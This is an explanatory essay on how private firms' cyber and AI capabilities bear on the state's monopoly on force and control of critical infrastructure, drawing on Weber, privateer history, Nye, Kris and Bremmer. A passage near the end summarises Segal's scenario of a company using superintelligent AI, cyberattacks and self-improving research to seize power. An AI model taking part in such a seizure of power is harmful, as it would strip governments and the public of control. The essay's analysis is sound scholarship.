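# Private Firms' Cyber and AI Capabilities, State Control of Critical Infrastructure, and the Monopoly on Force

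## What the monopoly on force and control of infrastructure mean

The monopoly on force is the principle that, inside a country, only the state and those it authorises may rightfully use physical force. Political theorists commonly treat it as what distinguishes a state from a company, a church or a gang. Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, such as electricity, water, banking and telecommunications, whose failure would do a country serious harm. In many countries, private companies own or run much of it, and governments now depend on commercial satellites and data centres. A handful of companies have also built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can find weaknesses in software and use them to break into computers, an ability previously limited mainly to intelligence agencies and a few specialists.

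Scholars and officials disagree about how private firms' cyber and AI capabilities affect the state. Some think power is spreading away from governments, some think it is concentrating in a few AI firms, and others think governments keep the means that decide a conflict. They disagree partly about what the terms mean. A company may own a cable without having the right to cut it, and cutting it, even if harmful, is not clearly violence. Force and infrastructure therefore need separate definitions.

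### Weber's definition

Most later writers use the definition of the state that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919): a community of people that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. Weber defined the state by its means rather than its tasks because he thought political bodies had, at one time or another, taken on almost every task. By this definition, a technology company does not become a state by running satellites or defending a government's networks, even though states also do this work.

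The monopoly is on the right to use force, so unauthorised force does not by itself break it. A man who robs a shop uses force, but hardly anyone recognises his right to, while nearly everyone recognises the right of the police to arrest him. Weber also wrote that other institutions and individuals may use force to the extent that the state permits it. A licensed private guard who restrains an intruder does not break the monopoly, because the state gave him that right, set its limits and can take it back. An army that no state has licensed does break it, if it holds ground and people there begin to obey it. The bracketed word "successfully" makes the monopoly partly a matter of degree. A government that still claims the sole right to use force in a province its police cannot enter has lost the monopoly there.

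The definition relies on a distinction between capability, the ability to do something, and authority, the recognised right to decide whether anyone does it. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. He defined authority more narrowly, as existing where people obey a command because it is a command and generally believe that the person giving it has the right to do so. In his example, a large bank that can dictate terms to smaller ones has power over them, but it has authority only if its managers can issue orders and expect the other banks to follow them regardless of content. He conceded that the line blurs in practice, since there are many steps between owing money and being a debt slave.

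A February 2026 dispute fits the bank example fairly well. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Michael Froman asked in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can restrict its use of a decisive military technology. In Weber's terms, Anthropic was withholding a capability, but it claimed no right to use force or to license anyone else to use it. That leaves the monopoly on force intact by definition, though a state's authority may be worth less if it cannot get the tools it wants.

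### How states came to hold the monopoly

For several centuries, European states used private parties to help fight their wars. A privateer was a private warship whose captain held a letter of marque, a government licence to attack and seize enemy shipping. Privateers helped the United States win its war of independence and fight the War of 1812. *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers* classes privateering as contracting out, since the government still set the terms. Privateers appealed to rulers because they provided a fleet without the ruler having to pay for one.

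Often only a licence separated a privateer from a pirate. The review *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005) quotes a passage on this from *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson's history of private violence. A subject could hold a licence, lose it after a year and count as a pirate, then receive an amnesty and a new licence six months later. His ship and guns might be the same throughout.

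Chartered trading companies held far wider powers. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call them company-states, meaning profit-seeking firms whose founding charters gave them sovereign powers of war, peace and rule. The Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter let it build fortresses, appoint governors and armed forces, and make treaties in the Dutch government's name. A seventeenth-century English observer quoted in Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy* reckoned that the company could send forty or fifty warships to sea and put thirty thousand men on land. The English East India Company kept three armies, in Bengal, Bombay and Madras. According to the National Army Museum, around 7,000 of its troops defeated nearly 40,000 opponents at Buxar in 1764.

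All this was formally delegated, like the guard's power under his licence, but the Dutch company often pursued its own ends at the expense of Dutch foreign policy, as Sharman notes. The almost two-year lag in communication between Europe and the company's Asian headquarters made it hard to stop. Some companies even fought the states that had chartered them. So it isn't enough that a licence exists. It also matters whether the government can supervise the licensee and enforce a withdrawal of the licence.

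From the late eighteenth century, Parliament passed a series of acts that brought the East India Company under government control, but state and private force remained mixed for a long time. The British government ran the Opium War of 1839–1842 against China, yet the most advanced ship in the war, the steam gunboat *Nemesis*, belonged to the Company and sailed as a private vessel under a letter of marque. Between 1850 and 1870, the British state stripped both the East India Company and the Hudson's Bay Company of their sovereign powers. In the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* of April 1856, the powers that had just ended the Crimean War agreed that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The declaration bound only the governments that joined it, and the United States never did. Some American legislators now want to revive letters of marque against cybercriminals.

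To explain why states gave up private violence, which was cheap, Thomson looked at the practices of rulers, who had competed to exploit it abroad and then had to live with the consequences. Privateers, for example, tended to turn pirate when a war ended. In Sharman's summary of her argument, rulers came to feel that private violence complicated their diplomacy and their control at home, even though it still worked. They first stopped commissioning it and then outlawed it. Weber put more stress on material causes. Feudal vassals brought their own equipment to war, which gave them a hold over their lords, and princes built the modern state by taking the means of war away from such people until no official owned the weapons he controlled. Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, distrusts accounts of steady monopolisation and prefers to study how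 private violence served state-building and trade in each period.

If Thomson is right, governments can end a private use of force by withdrawing recognition from it, even while the private forces remain effective. Weber's history suggests that they must also take ownership of the material means, which a government has not done if it rents its satellites, software and AI models from private firms.

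The fully national army was fairly short-lived. *Cooperation amidst Competition*, an Oxford project on the financing and supply of European war, dates its end to around 1990, after which states came to depend more on private military and security companies. The project rejects the phrase "return of the mercenary" because modern conditions differ too much from early modern ones. *The Market for Force* (2005), by the political scientist Deborah Avant, argues that hiring such companies shifts influence over violence towards their managers and whoever pays them, and that states with capable institutions handle the risks best.

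Feldman (2011), in *War and Privatization*, distinguished between authorising war and supplying it. Authorising war means deciding that military force will be used and who will use it, while supplying war means carrying out the tasks that follow. He argued that private actors may not justifiably authorise war, because doing so would impose considerable risks on other people. A contractor who guards a convoy under a government's orders supplies force, whereas the East India Company at its height both authorised and supplied it.

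A company's gain is not always the state's loss. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that governments build up AI firms with subsidies and access to chips, and that the firms in turn supply governments with surveillance systems and weapons. Privateering involved a similar bargain. The paper also mentions the East India Company as a forerunner of today's technology giants.

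### Critical infrastructure and who owns it

A state needs more than armies to govern. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the definition of such infrastructure that American officials cite most often, written by Congress after the attacks of September 2001. It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal agencies divide them into 16 sectors. The word "virtual" allows the definition to cover software and cloud computing (renting storage and processing in someone else's data centres).

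Officials have found the definition hard to apply. The Department of Homeland Security's database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list had 1,404 entries in May 2021, and the department placed only 88 of them in the top level.

This casts some doubt on the best-known number in the field, which is that private companies own 85 per cent of American critical infrastructure. The White House's 2002 *National Strategy for Homeland Security* called the private sector the "owner of 85 percent of our infrastructure" but gave no source. In *Is It Really 85 Percent?* (2021), Paul Rosenzweig, a former official of the Department of Homeland Security, traced the figure through a 2011 report by the federal emergency agency to a 2009 report by congressional auditors. The auditors had credited the Department of Homeland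 Security, of which the emergency agency is a part. Two thorough federal studies that preceded the strategy, from 1997 and January 2001, do not contain the figure. Rosenzweig concluded that it was probably an estimate, made in good faith and without data. It is also unclear which set of infrastructure the percentage referred to, since the government's own database held 160 items a year after the strategy was published.

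Three George Washington University students, advised by Rosenzweig, later counted owners in three sectors: water, non-nuclear energy, and food and agriculture. The results depend heavily on whether one counts utilities or the people they serve. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, highlights their result for Florida, where private owners hold 77 per cent of utilities but the publicly owned 23 per cent serve 92 per cent of the population. Dale Peterson, who writes on the security of industrial control systems, found in the study's water figures that public bodies serve 95 per cent of people in Texas and 91 per cent in New York, but only 38 per cent in Delaware. By his quick estimate, they serve more than 85 per cent of Americans, so for water the well-known ratio of 85 per cent private to 15 per cent public is roughly reversed.

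By contrast, more than 80 per cent of the country's energy infrastructure is in private hands, according to a figure from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, cited in the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*. Like the old 85 per cent figure, it is an official statement given without supporting evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with Rosenzweig's impression that government controls much of the sector. The Congressional Research Service says only that "much" of American infrastructure is private, and the evidence for all sectors together supports little more than that.

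Public ownership also does not guarantee that a system is well protected. Peterson judged the mostly public water sector to be far behind the large private electricity, oil and gas companies in securing its industrial equipment.

### Four kinds of control

Ownership is one of several forms of control over a system, and different parties often hold the others. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, notes that many parties invest in, own, operate and regulate infrastructure. The power to grant or withdraw access should be considered separately, because a company can pressure a customer with that power alone.

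Control of a power grid that a private company owns under public regulation can be divided among several parties. The shareholders own the lines and substations, collect the profit, can sell the business, and decide through their managers how much to invest. Engineers in a control room, who may work for a different firm, operate the grid by matching supply to demand from second to second. Someone must also decide who gets connected and on what terms, which customers to cut off for not paying, and which districts lose power first in a shortage. A legislature and a regulator make the rules on the prices the company may charge, the safety standards it must meet, its duty to serve everyone in its area, and who may buy it.

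Suppose a cold spell leaves the grid short of power, and the government wants hospitals to keep their power. It doesn't need to own the grid to decide this, because the regulator can order in advance that hospitals be cut last. During the shortage, though, the outcome depends on the company's engineers, who are able to black out any district but are authorised to cut only those in the plan. If they depart from the plan, the regulator can fine the company, and the legislature can revoke its licence or nationalise the grid. Those measures take months or years, whereas the engineers can cause a blackout in minutes. The government therefore tends to prevail in the long run, but the operator can prevail for a night, and a crisis may not allow more time than that. The government's rules also apply only within its jurisdiction, so the fine would be much harder to collect if the control room were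 in another country.

A hacker can take over the operation of a grid without owning any of it or having any right to touch it. The hacker usually starts with a vulnerability, a software flaw that someone can abuse, such as a remote login page that fails to check passwords properly. An exploit is a working way to abuse that flaw, often a short program. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit has traditionally taken scarce skill. It is harder to say whether a blackout caused by a hacker counts as physical force in Weber's sense, since he was writing about soldiers and police.

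Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of firms build these models, usually keep them on computers they own or rent, and let customers use them over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission.

The four kinds of control apply to AI models as they do to the grid. The developer of a closed model owns it, operates it and decides who has access, under whatever rules governments have made. A developer that publishes the weights may keep legal ownership and attach a licence, but it gives up control over operation and access. In practice it cannot regain that control, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

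## The view that power is spreading away from governments

Some scholars and officials think that governments are losing power to private parties. The American political scientist Joseph Nye set out an early version of this view in *Cyber Power* (2010). He distinguished power transition, in which one state gains on another (as China has on the United States), from power diffusion, in which states as a group lose ground to companies, criminal gangs, activists and individuals. Transitions are familiar from history, but Nye thought diffusion was newer, and that because of it "more things are happening outside the control of even the most powerful states".

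He explained the spread of power mainly by falling costs. In his talk *The Future of Power*, Nye (2011) recalled that when he worked at the State Department in the 1970s, only the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph any place on earth at a resolution of one metre. The ability cost billions of dollars and was highly secret. By 2011, anyone could see such pictures free on Google Earth. Both governments still had their satellites, but they had lost the advantage of being the only ones with such pictures.

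Nye expected the effect to be stronger in computer networks than at sea or in the air. Pirates can trouble a strait, but they cannot afford the aircraft carriers and submarines needed to control an ocean, so it makes sense to say that a navy dominates the sea. A network attack can cost very little. When Nye wrote, criminals rented out botnets, groups of hijacked computers that can swamp a website with traffic, for a few hundred dollars. By one estimate, a virus called the Love Bug, released by a hacker in the Philippines, did $15 billion of damage. Large states also have more to lose than their attackers, because their armed forces and economies depend on complicated systems that are easy to disrupt.

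Even so, Nye argued that "Power diffusion is not the same as power equalization." Flooding a website with traffic takes few resources, but breaking into a military communications system took the resources of a large intelligence agency. Cables, servers and company staff are also always located in some government's territory. Yahoo changed what it sent to users in France, and Google removed hate speech from its German search results, because they otherwise faced fines, jail and the loss of those markets. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the Chinese government cut off 19 million people from text messages, international calls and nearly all of the internet. Nye concluded that states remain the most powerful actors, but that many others also have power.

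### The sovereignty gap

Nye focused mostly on what different actors can do. In *Private Sector Cyberweapons* (2019), the Oxford scholar Lucas Kello asked how this spread of power affects a state's basic duty to protect the people and businesses under its rule. He argued that cyber threats open a "sovereignty gap", meaning that private companies can no longer assume their government can protect them against all the threats that matter. For example, an American oil company can reasonably expect the US military to stop pirates from seizing its property in the Persian Gulf, but not to give it the same protection against skilled criminals who break into its computers.

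Part of the problem is that governments often can't see the attack. Keith Alexander, when he led both the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, said his agencies would probably miss an attack on Wall Street. Kello cites an estimate that companies took 240 days on average to notice an intruder. Companies have resisted closer government monitoring of their networks because they want to keep commercial information private. The state also relies on those networks, since 98 per cent of US government communications, including classified ones, travel over civilian systems, according to a book that Kello cites.

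In *Today's Revolution*, the law professor Kristen Eichensehr (2018) reviewed Kello's book on the subject and identified three forms of the gap. Private groups can threaten a state's security. Private companies provide national security in ways earlier governments would have considered an unacceptable surrender of their role. Private hackers may also intervene in a conflict between two states and push it in a direction that neither government wants.

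The gap is weaker evidence for diffusion than it first appears. Kello thinks governments are least able to protect companies against persistent, highly skilled intruders, and he gives China and Russia as examples. To that extent, the gap reflects the strength of foreign states. When Russian intelligence breaks into a bank, for example, no private party gains power.

Kello's remarks on skills support the diffusion view better. Large technology companies can pay many times what intelligence agencies pay, and they employ most of the relevant experts. Cisco's routers, Google's search engine and Microsoft's operating systems give those companies lawful access to a large share of the world's internet traffic and equipment. Kello infers that they could develop sophisticated cyberweapons if they chose to. But he opposes letting companies strike back at attackers, mainly because he fears that they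 would start or worsen conflicts between states. In the United States and Britain, only the government has the authority to strike back, so he is mainly describing a shift in capability. He also accepts that states "retain their primacy".

### Why firms can refuse

David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, goes further in *Non-State Entities and National Security* (2026). He argues that companies have gained a say in what governments do, as well as the ability to do things governments need done. His term "non-state entities" also covers universities and individuals, though most of his examples are large companies.

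He begins with technology, data and talent. In the twentieth century, the US government played a key part in developing microelectronics, radar, satellite navigation and the internet, but private organisations now often lead in cloud computing, advanced chips, biometrics and autonomous systems. Companies also produced over 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Commercial markets offer far more personal data than American intelligence agencies could lawfully collect by other means. Most of this data comes from "free" online services. The director of national intelligence acknowledged in 2024 that companies have specialists whom the government lacks.

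Kris warns against overstating the shift. Private companies also invented useful things in the last century, such as DuPont's Teflon, which the Apollo programme used, and in April 2026 he thought that states were "probably still preeminent" in cryptography. His view of cryptography looks weaker since December, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had discovered flaws in some of the methods that keep the internet secure, during tests of models they had not yet released.

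Senior officials have voiced the same concern. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025), the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned that power was becoming "more diffuse, more unpredictable" as control over advanced technologies passed from states to corporations and sometimes to individuals. She named no company, gave no example, and spent more time on Russia than on any other threat. Her speech is good evidence that the diffusion view is held at the top of a major intelligence service, but it adds little evidence that the view is correct.

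Kris gives three reasons why a more capable company would also be willing to refuse a government, one of which is its customer base. Traditional arms makers sold mainly to the US government and to foreign militaries it approved, so they had strong reasons to cooperate with it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earn money from civilians and foreigners, and Kris thinks such firms "can afford to buck the preferences of states".

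Kris's next reason is that suppliers increasingly lease services instead of selling equipment. An army that buys a tank can drive it without asking the manufacturer, but the intelligence agencies' shared cloud and the Pentagon's programme for linking its forces' command systems both rely on companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to keep providing a service. Kris argues that a company that helps to run an operation day by day finds it harder to disclaim responsibility for the result, and so comes under more pressure to set conditions.

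Leasing also lets the supplier enforce its conditions. *The Illusion of Sovereignty* (Andreichyn and Demediuk, 2026) argues that states increasingly rent their capacity for self-defence, and that a provider of digital infrastructure can withdraw it in the middle of an operation, which gives the provider's managers a "de facto veto" over a sovereign state's military. Its main example is the Starlink satellite network in Ukraine. Mykhailo Andreichyn is a security researcher, and Serhii Demediuk coordinated Ukraine's cyber defence during the Russian invasion.

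Kris's remaining reason is political. In the twentieth century, governments regulated important suppliers broadly and heavily, especially in wartime, and the telephone company AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Regulation is now more piecemeal, even during wars, and public support for security work is less reliable. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, technology companies resisted government demands for data and adopted encryption that they could not undo. Some refused to sell facial recognition to police forces. In 2018, Google decided to stop helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, though it later reversed that decision.

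Kris distinguishes this from the older worry about mercenaries and contractors, to whom states hand over tasks. Here the state keeps the task but uses a private capability to perform it. Soldiers may fire a missile whose targeting depends on a company's algorithm running on a commercial cloud. In Feldman's terms, the government still authorises the force and its own troops use it. The company has no letter of marque, but it can obstruct the operation without one. Kris objects that the company's directors do not answer to voters, an objection that applies whichever side of a dispute one prefers.

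### From dependence to a say in decisions

Put together, the diffusion argument has three steps:

1. Private companies come to hold technology, data and skills that governments need for defence, intelligence and essential services.
2. Government operations come to depend on what those companies provide.
3. Because of this dependence, the companies gain a say in what governments decide.

The evidence for the first two is fairly strong, at least for the United States and Ukraine. The argument depends on the third, because a government can rely completely on a supplier without giving it any say. An army cannot fight without food, but farmers have no veto over its campaigns, because there are many of them and a government at war can requisition grain.

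A theory from sociology makes the condition more exact. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a feature of a relationship and never of one party alone. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. Since dependence usually runs both ways, a company's advantage over a government is a difference:

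*company's advantage = government's dependence on the company − company's dependence on the government*

Many statements of the diffusion view cover only the government's dependence on the company, but Kris also considers the company's dependence on the government. The government becomes more dependent as it moves to leased services, while the company becomes less dependent as it gains civilian and foreign customers. Emerson defined dependence broadly enough to include coercion, since a company may depend on a government for licences, market access and its managers' freedom. A supplier therefore has a strong position only if it is hard to replace and hard to coerce.

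Whether a government can replace a supplier depends partly on how much time it has. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced in early 2026 that his department would stop using Anthropic's products within six months, while reports said it was relying extensively on the company's model Claude in its war with Iran. That timetable suggests that the Pentagon could not drop Claude immediately but did not consider it irreplaceable. If so, any hold Anthropic had over the department would last only until the department had finished replacing Claude.

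Governments can also act in advance to shorten such periods. In Emerson's scheme, the weaker party can learn to want less of what the other controls, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the other party, or deny that party alternatives, often by forming a coalition. For a government, that could mean keeping a manual fallback, paying for a second cloud supplier, becoming a bigger customer, or agreeing common terms with other governments so that the company can't sell elsewhere on better ones. Ukraine had alternative sources of internet access more or less by accident. Andreichyn and Demediuk credit its fragmented market of thousands of providers with keeping the country connected at the start of the invasion.

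Some governments can coerce a company much more easily than others. Andreichyn and Demediuk point out that the United States has contracts and the Defense Production Act, a law it can use to compel companies to put defence needs first. Ukraine received Starlink as emergency help and had no procurement contract with Starlink's owner, SpaceX, so it had no service obligation to enforce.

Nye and Kris draw nearly opposite conclusions from the fact that large technology companies sell all over the world. Nye expected such companies to obey local law, because they had a legal status and a brand to protect in each country. Kris expects them to be more independent, because no single government provides most of their revenue. Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on how much of a company's business, staff and equipment a government can reach. Kris's argument is therefore weaker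 for a company's host state, whose law governs it, than for a distant government that buys from it.

Even a company with a clear advantage may not use it to influence policy. R. Harrison Wagner's *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* showed that, in trade between states, the less dependent side does not automatically gain political influence. It gains influence only if trading economic benefits for political concessions leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone. Similarly, a cloud supplier may simply charge more when a ministry depends heavily on it. The supplier will ask for limits on surveillance or targeting only if it, its staff or its other customers care enough about those limits to give up some money, and the ministry will agree only if it would rather accept the limits than pay the higher price.

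### States that dominate firms

Kris describes two trends, one in which companies limit states and another in which states use rewards and threats to dominate companies. The US government has reportedly taken equity stakes and shares of revenue in important firms, and has used its regulatory and investigative powers to help allies and hurt opponents. Its defence department now requires suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of what they sell. When Anthropic refused two uses of its models, the department designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts.

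The government's ability to retaliate could be read as refuting the diffusion view, but its pressure on the companies is also a sign of dependence, since governments seldom go to such lengths against suppliers they can easily do without. Kris sees no reason to expect the two trends to cancel out. These companies run much of private life as well as military systems, so a government that controls them gains reach into news, science and markets that it would never have gained by controlling an arms maker. His proposed reforms therefore include protections for companies against state coercion as well as limits on their power.

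The diffusion view also contains a tension about who gains power. Nye's argument rests on falling costs, which let in hackers, activists and small states. Most of Kris's examples, however, are companies with data centres, satellites and specialist staff that very few organisations can afford. Falling costs cannot explain these companies' position, because it depends on entry being expensive. Power that moves from a government to three or four cloud suppliers has hardly spread.

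## The view that a few AI firms are gaining state-like power

The best-known argument that power is gathering in a few companies is Ian Bremmer's "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Bremmer, an American political scientist who founded the risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that a handful of large technology companies now rival states for geopolitical influence. Analysts usually call the international order unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, depending on how many great powers it has. Bremmer uses "technopolar" to include technology companies among those powers.

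### Sovereignty over digital space

Bremmer wrote that these companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. He meant that they created it, write its rules and own much of the infrastructure it runs on. His main example, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), was their response to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, as did the payment and shopping companies PayPal, Stripe and Shopify. Amazon, Apple and Google banished Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No government told the companies to do this. Bremmer also credited Microsoft, rather than the National Security Agency or Cyber Command, with first discovering the Russian hackers who broke into US government agencies in 2020. The security firm FireEye, also a private company, had found them first.

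Bremmer thought older corporate giants were different from technology companies because they operated in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge. He included the East India Company among them, which seems backwards, because the Company raised armies and fought wars and no technology company does either. In Weber's terms, a platform has something like authority over its users, who mostly accept that it may set rules for its own service. But the worst it can do to them is shut them out. Amazon could stop hosting Parler, but it couldn't arrest anyone for moving the site elsewhere. Bremmer's evidence therefore bears more on the control of infrastructure than on the monopoly on force.

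The Harvard scholar Stephen Walt replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that governments write and enforce the rules companies depend on, such as limited liability. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force, which Walt called "the ultimate weapon". Companies have no territory, taxes, courts or police. App store commissions and platform appeals processes look a little like taxes and courts, but both rest on contracts that state courts enforce.

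Defenders of the thesis answer that this objection applies an old test to a new kind of power. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) defines influence in the emerging order by control over data, algorithms and servers rather than territory and military might. Alex Pentland of MIT, in a comment published by the Boston Global Forum, called the choice between states and technology a false dichotomy because both are reshaping the world order. Later events have also weakened one of Walt's arguments. He wrote that in an emergency people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple, but a few months later Ukraine's government was relying on SpaceX to stay online.

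Bremmer and Walt disagree less than their titles suggest. Bremmer accepted in 2021 that states create corporations and, like Nye, that corporations' servers and staff sit on state territory, so governments have means to rein them in. He thought governments' ability and willingness to use those means varied by country, but he did not expect them to give way without resisting. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, argued in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* (2022) that governments were already using those means, and that capital often depends on the state more than the reverse. China's government had tightened its control over its technology sector, and Washington had restricted chip exports to China although this hurt Apple and Intel. Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter partly with Saudi money, was trying not to anger any government he could not safely ignore.

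### Bremmer's revision in 2025

The 2021 essay sketched three possible futures, in which states reassert control over a fragmented internet, companies break free of national boundaries, or a technological elite replaces governments as the provider of public goods. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer wrote that the outcome was "not quite any of the scenarios I originally envisioned". His *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025) describes the future as a "messy hybrid one shaped by two poles of concentrated power". The poles are the United States, where a few companies and their leaders increasingly shape national policy, and China, where the Communist Party controls the companies.

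Bremmer also changed his account of what the companies want. Some of the entrepreneurs he had called "techno-utopians" in 2021 had hoped to make the state obsolete. By 2025, he thought they were trying to capture it, partly because AI, aerospace and quantum computing need government backing to grow. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump and a Republican Congress, and then received sweeping influence over federal agencies. Bremmer now worried less about companies displacing the state than about the two merging, with neither answerable to the public.

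According to *How technology is reshaping the world order* (2026), governments hesitate to rein in technology companies because growth and national security depend on what the companies build. Bremmer added that foreign governments avoid cracking down on American companies for fear of retaliation from Washington.

The revised thesis fits events better, but it concedes much of Drezner's case, because a company that needs Washington's protection abroad is hardly Washington's rival. The thesis is also harder to test now, since it can count as fusion whether the company or the government gets its way. The Pentagon's decision in 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk is evidence against any claim that AI companies as a group have captured the American state. The decision fits Bremmer's narrower remark that only "politically endorsed" parts of the industry enjoy the state's protection,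 which the state can withdraw.

### What frontier AI costs

Bremmer wrote his first essay before ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 he argued that AI strengthens his case because only a handful of companies have the computing power, data and engineers to build advanced systems. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes a fuller argument in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), starting with a comparison of public and private spending. The US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

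That is a ratio of about 33 to 1, but the two figures cover different years and measure different things. The first is non-military research spending. The second is mostly money that investors put into AI companies, which may spend it on research, salaries or advertising, or not spend it for years. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

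According to Stanford HAI data, US government grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI, including military ones, came to about $5.9 billion in 2024. Comparing figures from that year alone brings the ratio of private to public funding down to about 19 to 1. The comparison is still rough, because the public figure probably misses classified work and the private figure leaves out what Google or Microsoft spend from their own revenue.

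The gap has since widened. Stanford HAI found that American private investment in AI rose 160 per cent in 2025 to $285.9 billion, and that 28 deals worldwide exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, about twice the total value of the US government's AI grants and contracts over the previous 12 years. The Chinese state plays a much bigger part in funding AI. Its guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, so the dominance of private over public money is largely an American pattern.

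Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4. A chart in Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* (2026) puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

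Most rich countries could afford the few hundred million dollars for a final training run. The larger obstacle is the cost of everything around that run, including failed experiments, and of doing it all again for the next model. According to Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that went on training, research and internal use, which is about as much as the US government's recorded AI grants and contracts for all of 2024. The US government has chosen to spend little relative to its wealth, but most other governments could not afford this sum.

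A more popular comparison sets a company's market value against a country's gross domestic product (GDP). World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* mentions how often people call corporations "colossal" beside small countries. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), reports before Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which is in the same range as Spain's GDP. But market value is what investors would pay today for a claim on all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. The closest equivalent for a company is its yearly value added, or revenue minus what it buys from suppliers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a pace of about $67 billion a year. The valuation is 22 to 30 times that annual figure, and the company's value added would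 be lower than its revenue because its computing bill has to be subtracted.

This objection does not refute Bremmer's thesis, which is based on what companies control rather than how big they are. GDP and market value also do not measure power very well, since a government cannot spend its country's whole GDP and a company cannot spend its market value.

### Knowledge and a decisive lead

Segal also argues that the leading companies understand their systems better than regulators do, so a sudden advance or a hidden weakness could catch governments unprepared. Companies have been disclosing less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. A regulator who relies on a company to explain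 its model can't easily dispute the explanation. This disadvantage is easier to overcome than the cost of training, though, because a government can hire evaluators or require disclosure without building its own model.

The most far-reaching part of the argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. Many leaders of frontier companies think it could arrive within three to five years if larger models keep improving at predictable rates. Segal writes that companies that achieved it could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. This is the only part of the argument that directly concerns the monopoly on force, and it is also the most speculative. Segal stresses that superintelligence is not a given. To seize power, a company would also have to keep its lead long enough to use it, and its staff and government would have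 to fail to stop it.

He also describes nearer-term dangers that don't require superintelligence. Companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government rules, or cut off a weaker state's access to models and computing power during a tax dispute.

Competition limits what any one company can do. According to Stanford HAI data reported by Quartz, Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese competitor by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, and the lead had changed hands repeatedly in the preceding year. A government that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another, so in Emerson's scheme it depends less on each. But competition would not help the government if every frontier company refused the same use or demanded the same exemption from a law.

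Competition could also produce the dominance it is supposed to prevent. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI do AI research because the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the first company to automate its research could keep widening its lead. Segal similarly argues that rapid AI self-improvement could prevent other countries from ever catching up with the leaders.

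### Who holds the computing power

The companies that build the leading AI models often do not own the computers that run them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Its data do not cover every chip, but they still show that ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

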